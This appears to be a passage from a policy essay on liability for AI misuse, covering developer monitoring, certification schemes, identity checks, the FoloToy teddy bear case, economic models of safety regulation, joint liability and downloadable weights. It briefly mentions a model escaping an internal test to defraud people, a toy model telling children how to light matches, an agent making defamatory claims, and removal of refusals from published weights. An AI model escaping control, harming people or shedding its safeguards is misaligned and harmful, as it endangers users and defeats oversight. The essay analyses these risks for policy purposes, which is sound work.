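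Anthropic, Google and OpenAI look for misuse and publish some of what they find, despite the legal risk. They may want to protect their reputations or show courts that they took care. According to Khaama Press, OpenAI answered California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in partly by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet decided how much credit such reports deserve.

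### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

The voluntary certification scheme that Ball proposed in 2025 would resolve the dilemma by removing most lawsuits over users' misuse. A government commission would license several private bodies to write the safety standards and audit developers once a year. The protection would have limits:

- It wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
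- It wouldn't cover the developer's own use. If a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded strangers, they could still sue, and the same would presumably be true of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.
- Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply.
- The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. If the commission revoked the body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection.

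Ball also suggests a weaker version that would fully protect developers only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, a court would either give the developer no special protection or presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A legislature could also apply that presumption to every claim.

Ball's case against liability for misuse rests on a comparison between AI and other technologies that the whole economy uses. A person defrauded over the telephone can't sue the phone company, and it would make no sense to sue an electricity supplier because a customer had misused its power. He argues that almost any harm is foreseeable from a technology as general as intelligence, so liability for misuse would have no natural limit. He also expects lawyers to pursue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more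 to blame.

A phone company doesn't normally listen to its customers' calls, but AI developers run software that reads users' requests, and they can refuse the dangerous ones. This weakens the comparison between the two. Governments and United Nations panels used to uncover weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic says it can now identify some weapons work itself.

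The strongest objection to Ball's proposal is that it would give developers less reason to use this knowledge. In the example above, a certified developer would pay no damages whether there were ten victims or four. It would follow the private body's standards, but if it noticed a new kind of fraud that the standards didn't cover, it would gain no legal benefit from stopping that fraud. The private body couldn't easily update its standards, because it would depend on developers to report the fraud.

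Ball has a good reply, since he lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that such a system might encourage. If the private body required monitoring, a developer that no longer feared its own records being used against it would have less reason to monitor badly. The exception for recklessness might also catch a developer that found the fraud and ignored it. But the exception brings back part of the dilemma, because a developer that never looked might count as merely careless and keep its protection.

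The threat that a private certifier could lose its licence is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. If one developer's failure could cost every developer with the same certifier its protection from lawsuits, they all have reason to avoid a lax certifier. However, a commission might hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits because of one company's failure. It would also have less evidence to act on, since fewer lawsuits would mean fewer internal documents in court.

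A presumption of reasonable care would preserve more of the incentive than full protection, because victims could still win by showing that a developer had ignored what it knew. Ball expects some developers would then decline to take part. Lower participation seems acceptable if the alternative is to protect developers that fail to act on evidence of misuse. A legislature could also deny the presumption to any developer that didn't monitor for misuse and report what it found.

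### Identity checks and shared warnings

Developers can also check who people are before giving them access to the riskiest capabilities. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work that both attackers and defenders do. It lets defenders continue tasks that the company restricts for other users. These checks can also make a ban more effective, because a banned user can't return just by opening an account under an invented name.

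An attacker can get past an identity check by using someone else's access. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a company's stolen credentials for about three weeks. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google has found underground services that resell unauthorised access to advanced models. An identity check also can't establish what a person intends. The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and some might have passed a check of their credentials.

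How much privacy users lose depends on how many of them must identify themselves. If a developer checks everyone, millions of people will have their names attached to innocent questions about their health or marriages. If it checks only those who want help with dangerous biology or hacking, it affects far fewer people, most of whom already work for institutions that can vouch for them. Even then, the developer would hold a list of people with sensitive skills and their requests, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

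Sharing information about misuse can help where identity checks fail, because attackers often use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so a warning from one developer can help another recognise the stage carried out on its own model. Anthropic says it shares findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI gave the authorities information about both October operations. Ball points out that direct exchanges between competitors could break antitrust law, so a government agency or private body may have to act as intermediary.

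An intermediary could also estimate how many malicious users a developer misses. Suppose a developer has found 400 malicious users. The police and other developers independently identify 50 malicious users of the same model, and the developer had already found 20 of them. That suggests the developer detects about 40% of such users, and that there are about 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 in total. The true number is probably higher, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. The estimate would still be more informative than a count of banned accounts, and the intermediary could produce it just by matching accounts, without reading any conversations.

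Giving users' conversations to the police is a much greater intrusion. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* cites a report by The Verge that Anthropic gave a customer's messages to the police in September 2026. The customer now faces up to 15 years in prison under a Florida law on written threats. Developers may need to act quickly if someone's life is in danger, but people with violent thoughts, including some who would never act on them, may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to arrest.

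A law could therefore require developers to give a government agency regular aggregate figures on misuse, along with technical warning signs, in confidence. It could let them hand over a named person's conversations only under a court order or in an emergency. The figures should include how many banned users came back and how long each operation ran before the developer noticed it. To limit the monitoring dilemma, the law could bar plaintiffs from using these reports as evidence but let them demand the underlying records in court.

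## Who should answer for harm when other companies build on the model?

When an attacker uses a developer's model directly, the developer at least knows which account to close. When another company builds a product on the model, the developer may not know who the users are, and the company that knows them may not understand how the model fails.

### A teddy bear that talked about matches

The Singapore toymaker FoloToy sold a talking teddy bear, Kumma, that ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported that the bear had explained how to find and light matches and discussed sex in depth with its researchers. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI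 said that every company using its API must follow its rules, and that it monitors and enforces them. But OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG reported the problem, which PIRG had found using only a $99 bear.

OpenAI was better placed than any toymaker to know how its model fails, while FoloToy knew that it was selling to families with children. Parents probably knew little about either company, and after OpenAI's suspension it was unclear which model the bear used. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website said the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo's *AI teddy bear that talked fetishes and knives is back* found the same website crediting OpenAI's GPT-4o. FoloToy says that PIRG later tested the toy again and found it "better behaved". If FoloToy did move to Coze, the suspension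 ended OpenAI's involvement without taking the bear off the market.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft, finds the same division of knowledge across the industry. It adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs. According to the study, a risk may stay hidden from the company that finally uses the product because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it, or because it arises only when several companies' technologies work together.

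A rule for deployers alone can leave the product less safe than no rule at all, even though a regulator might reasonably start with deployers because they have a definite product and definite customers.

### How a weak rule for deployers can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat safety as a number that two companies raise in turn. The simplest version of their game has five steps:

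1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer's share is δ.
3. The developer raises safety from zero to β₀, which costs it c₀ × β₀².
4. The deployer raises safety further, to β₁, which costs it c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)².
5. Customers pay r × β₁, because they pay more for a safer product, and the companies split the money as agreed.

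Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are

developer: δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

In their worked example, Laufer and colleagues set c₀, c₁ and r to 1. Without a floor, each company adds safety until adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer, whose share is δ, adds δ/2 and the deployer adds (1 − δ)/2, so total safety is 0.50 however they split the revenue. An equal split gives the largest joint profit. Each company then adds 0.25, receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

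Now the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the requirement changes the developer's incentives. Previously, any safety the developer added raised the final level and therefore revenue. Now it can do less and leave the deployer to make up the difference. If they still split revenue equally, the developer would do no safety work and earn half of 0.49, or 0.245, while the deployer would do all the work and keep a profit of 0.0049.

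The companies negotiate the revenue split with this in mind. Laufer and colleagues assume in this example that they choose the split with the largest joint profit. The developer then gets 87.75% of the revenue. It adds 0.245 to safety, just enough to keep the deployer in the deal, and the deployer adds another 0.245 but makes no profit. Total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

| Floor | Developer's share of revenue | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
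|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 87.75% | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.36995 | 0 |
| 1 on the deployer | 75% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the deployer | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall of 0.01 is small, but safety can fall further. If a contract fixes the split at half each, then by the same formulas any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the floor, so the product could lose almost a quarter of its safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor backfires for every split that gives both companies a share.

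In the last row of the table, regulating both companies doubles safety, and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could have agreed to this themselves, but neither could trust the other to keep its word, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work and receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. The floors require both to do the work. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

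I calculated the third row from the paper's formulas, and it qualifies the case for regulating both companies. A floor of 1 on the deployer alone would produce the same safety, but the developer would take all the profit. In this example, a strict rule for deployers works, and the developer's floor mainly protects the deployer's income. That income may matter for safety in practice, since a deployer with no profit has little reason to stay in business or spend more than the minimum.

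Whether a minimum safety level backfires also depends on how the companies bargain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that sells to several competing deployers, and finds that a minimum for either side never reduces investment in safety. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests before it negotiates its fee, so if it skimps on safety, deployers face more work and it has to accept a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the split before the developer invests, so the developer can skimp without losing any of its share.

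Neither sequence fits a small toymaker that pays the published price for API access. A large bank may be able to test several models and bargain, which is closer to Tsoy's case. His model still gives a reason to regulate developers, because a developer may do too little safety work when deployers don't pay it for the full benefit. He covers frequent, minor errors, not catastrophes.

### Can the regulator measure what it regulates?

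Both models assume perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues' floors work only if the regulator can measure β₀ and β₁. Suppose a regulator wants to improve on a safety level of 0.50 and sets the deployer's floor at 0.54. If its test overstates safety by 10%, a product with a true level of 0.491 will pass. The regulator will have imposed a weak floor without knowing it, and safety may fall.

The regulator also has to know how safe the product would have been without a rule, because a minimum safety standard backfires only if it is set below that level. The regulator can't observe that level once the rule is in force, and companies that expect a rule have reason to understate it.

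The developer's level of safety is harder to measure than the deployer's. Testers can judge a toy by talking to it as a child would, but the model inside it may also write legal letters and summarise medical notes. The model has no single level of safety because its failure rate depends on the mix of uses, q. The regulator would have to choose a mix or set a separate minimum level for each setting. The rule on deployers alone is therefore easier to enforce.

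I don't think regulators should leave deployers alone until they can measure everything. The backfiring result is a reason to avoid combining a low minimum standard for deployers with no duty for developers. Where the regulator can't measure the developer's contribution, it could at least require the developer to test for known failures and disclose the results to deployers. This duty regulates process, but it makes it harder for the developer to leave all the work to its customers.

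### Charging everyone for the total

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the economics of accidents that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability tends to take too little care. Dividing the damages among them has a similar effect, because each party then gains only part of the benefit of its care.

Water regulators have a version of this problem when fertiliser runs off many farms into one river. They can measure the pollution in the river but can't tell how much came from each farm. The economist Kathleen Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed charging every farm according to the total. Segerson (1985) had set out the details in a working paper with the same title. Let x be the measured pollution and x̄ the target. Farm i pays

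t_i × (x − x̄) + k_i if x is above the target

t_i × (x − x̄) if it is not

where t_i is a rate per unit and k_i is a fixed penalty. Below the target the formula gives a negative number, so the farm receives money. The regulator can use the rate alone, the penalty alone or both. If it uses the rate alone and sets it equal to the damage done by one more unit of pollution, each farm saves the full value of every unit it prevents. Nobody needs to inspect the farms, and each farmer can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution.

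The same scheme could apply to a developer, the maker of a note-taking tool and the care agency that uses the tool. Together they cause $6 million of harm a year, and the developer could prevent $1.5 million of it by spending $1 million on a precaution. If the three split the cost of the harm equally, the developer won't take the precaution, because it would save only $500,000. If each must pay for the total harm, the developer will take it, because it would save the full $1.5 million.

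However, the regulator then collects three times the harm. Even after the developer takes its precaution, the three companies would pay a total of $13.5 million for $4.5 million of harm. Segerson accepts this imbalance because correcting it would bring back the weak incentive. Setting a target reduces what the companies pay. If the target is $4.5 million and harm comes to exactly that, nobody pays anything. But in a lucky year with only $3 million of harm, the government owes each company $1.5 million, or $4.5 million in all, for a $1.5 million improvement. Using only the fixed penalty avoids these payouts, but it doesn't reward a company that does more than its share.

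The scheme is also unfair to careful companies. If the toolmaker becomes careless and harm rises to $6.5 million, the developer owes $2 million even though it did everything right. A large developer could absorb that, but a small deployer might go bankrupt because of a fault in someone else's model. Once a company can't pay, the charge no longer deters it. Segerson suggests different rates for different polluters, with penalties adjusted to keep the incentives right, but the regulator would need to know what each polluter's precautions cost and how much they affect total harm.

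Most importantly, regulators can measure the total pollution in a river, but they usually can't measure the total harm from AI. Karp calls Segerson's charge an "ambient tax" and describes it as a tax on the aggregate level of pollution, so regulators don't need to measure each source but still need to measure the total. A care agency could check a sample of its own case notes, but nobody could do that for every product built on GPT-4o. I therefore think the scheme could work in a contract or a regulated sector with a few known companies, but not as a general rule for frontier AI.

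Other remedies for sources that regulators cannot observe, such as the input taxes and random fines listed in *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003), need less information. An input tax on AI might charge by the number of requests, which a host can count. But it would discourage use in general, and a careful deployer would pay as much per request as a careless one.

### Joint liability and who ends up paying

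A court doesn't need to measure how models are used across the economy, because it starts with one injury. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026, is broader than the Institute's bill on catastrophes. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If a court found the model defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm would be jointly liable. The victim could collect the full damages from any of them, and the one that paid could recover shares from the others.

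Suppose a court holds a toymaker 70% responsible and a developer 30% responsible for $10 million of harm, but the toymaker has only $1 million. If each company owed only its own share, the victims would receive $4 million. Under joint liability, they would receive all $10 million, $9 million of it from the developer. The developer therefore has a reason to check who its customers are and whether they could pay damages before selling them access. It may also turn away small companies that would have been careful.

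The developer isn't liable if it proves that someone else "substantially altered" the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The alteration must have changed the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), writing instructions for the model and connecting it to a database don't count. If a child had been hurt after following Kumma's advice about matches, OpenAI could hardly have relied on this exception just because FoloToy had told the model to speak as a bear. It could still have argued that GPT-4o wasn't defective or that the toymaker's choices were the real cause.

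In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball gives a case where the deployer's customer looks most to blame. A start-up turns a frontier model into a sales agent. A struggling company buys the agent and instructs it to be more aggressive, and in a small fraction of conversations the agent makes defamatory claims about competitors. A defamed competitor could plausibly sue the company, the start-up or the developer. Ball's objection to holding developers liable for customers' misuse applies here, since the developer is the richest of the three but not the most to blame.

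The bill addresses part of this objection, because the developer would pay only if its model was defective and helped to cause the harm. But the developer might have to pay first and then bring a second claim against the company that gave the instruction. Courts would divide the cost according to each defendant's part in the harm and in the defect, how close its actions were to the harm, and its access to information about the model's risks. The last factor puts more of the cost on whoever knew most, so it could also reward a company for knowing less. The bill partly prevents this by requiring developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

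The bill would also void any contract that makes another company in the chain cover the developer's liability. The Institute objects to such contracts because developers use them to push liability onto companies with little ability to test the model. That objection is fair for a toymaker, but less persuasive for the company in Ball's example, which chose the dangerous instruction and could have agreed in advance to pay for the consequences. The bill would void that agreement too, so the developer would have to recover the money in court.

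Joint liability also has a drawback that Segerson's scheme avoids. Once the companies have divided the damages, together they pay no more than the total harm, so each may again gain too little from its own precautions. A court can correct this by assigning the damages to the company that failed to take the cheapest precaution, but it must know which company that was.

### What a developer must tell a deployer

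European law relies more on duties that apply before anyone is hurt. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about what the models can and can't do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the party with the main duties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software, presumably including the developer of a model built into a toy.

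| | Institute's model bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| When the duties mainly apply | After harm, though developers must keep records in advance | Before release and during use, with product liability after harm |
| What the developer owes the deployer | Adequate warnings, and a share of damages if the model is defective | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits |
| Effect of a substantial change | The company that made it becomes the manufacturer, if the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm | The company that made it becomes the provider of the high-risk system |

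Documentation works well for risks that a supplier knows about but keeps confidential. A developer that has found its model less careful in long conversations could warn a toymaker whose customers may talk to a toy bear for an hour. But the developer can't warn about failures it hasn't found, and its documents won't describe dangers that appear only when the deployer gives the model a voice and a character and offers it to children.

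The developer would learn about those dangers only if deployers sent information back. A toymaker could report its users' ages, the complaints it receives and the conversations its filters block. The developer could then test its model under those conditions and warn other toymakers. Legally requiring deployers to report to the developer would be more useful than having the developer give them more warnings. Toymakers should report totals instead of individual conversations wherever possible, because the conversations are with children.

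*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that whoever controls the layer where a failure occurred should be liable for it, and notes that being recorded as a system's owner doesn't give a company control of every layer. This is sensible when the failure has one source. FoloToy controlled the bear's character, while OpenAI controlled the model's training and could cut off access. If the bear's character and the model's training together caused harm, a court would still have to divide the blame.

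### When the deployer downloads the weights

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the bear needed OpenAI's servers. If FoloToy had downloaded a model's weights and run them on its own machines, the developer could not have monitored FoloToy's use or cut off its access. The developer could have published a safer version, but FoloToy could have kept using the old one.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the deployer can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it. That assumption also fails when the weights can be downloaded, because anyone who has them can train the model further and remove its refusals. A developer might meet a safety floor of 0.5 on the day of release, and a deployer could reduce the model's safety to 0.1 the next week. Regulating both companies would still help with a toymaker that sells in shops, but not with an anonymous group that has no product to inspect.

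The Institute's bill would keep the developer liable in many of these cases. A change doesn't count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew or should have known that the release would enable it, and developers know that people strip safeguards from published models. If one developer publishes weights and another builds a stronger model from them, both count as manufacturers. The bill gives developers a strong reason to test how a model behaves with its safeguards removed before they publish it, and courts would consider whether they had done so.

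But the duty to keep records fits published weights badly, because it covers logs that the developer doesn't have. A court may hold missing records against a developer but doesn't have to, and doing so would be unfair when someone else holds the logs. It would be better to require the companies that run downloaded models commercially to keep the logs, since only they can do so and they can also withdraw the product.

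Victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm. Segerson's approach avoids this by charging every developer of published weights for the total harm done with such models. A university that published a small, harmless model would then owe money for a crime committed with another developer's much stronger one. Few developers would continue to publish weights, which would be a loss to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines so that its patients' records stay there.

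For most published models, I think it is fairest to hold commercial deployers liable first, and to hold the developer liable for defects that tests before release should have found. That isn't enough for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The person who misuses it may be impossible to find or unable to pay, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The regulator's only reliable chance to prevent the harm is before publication, when it can test the model with its safeguards removed.
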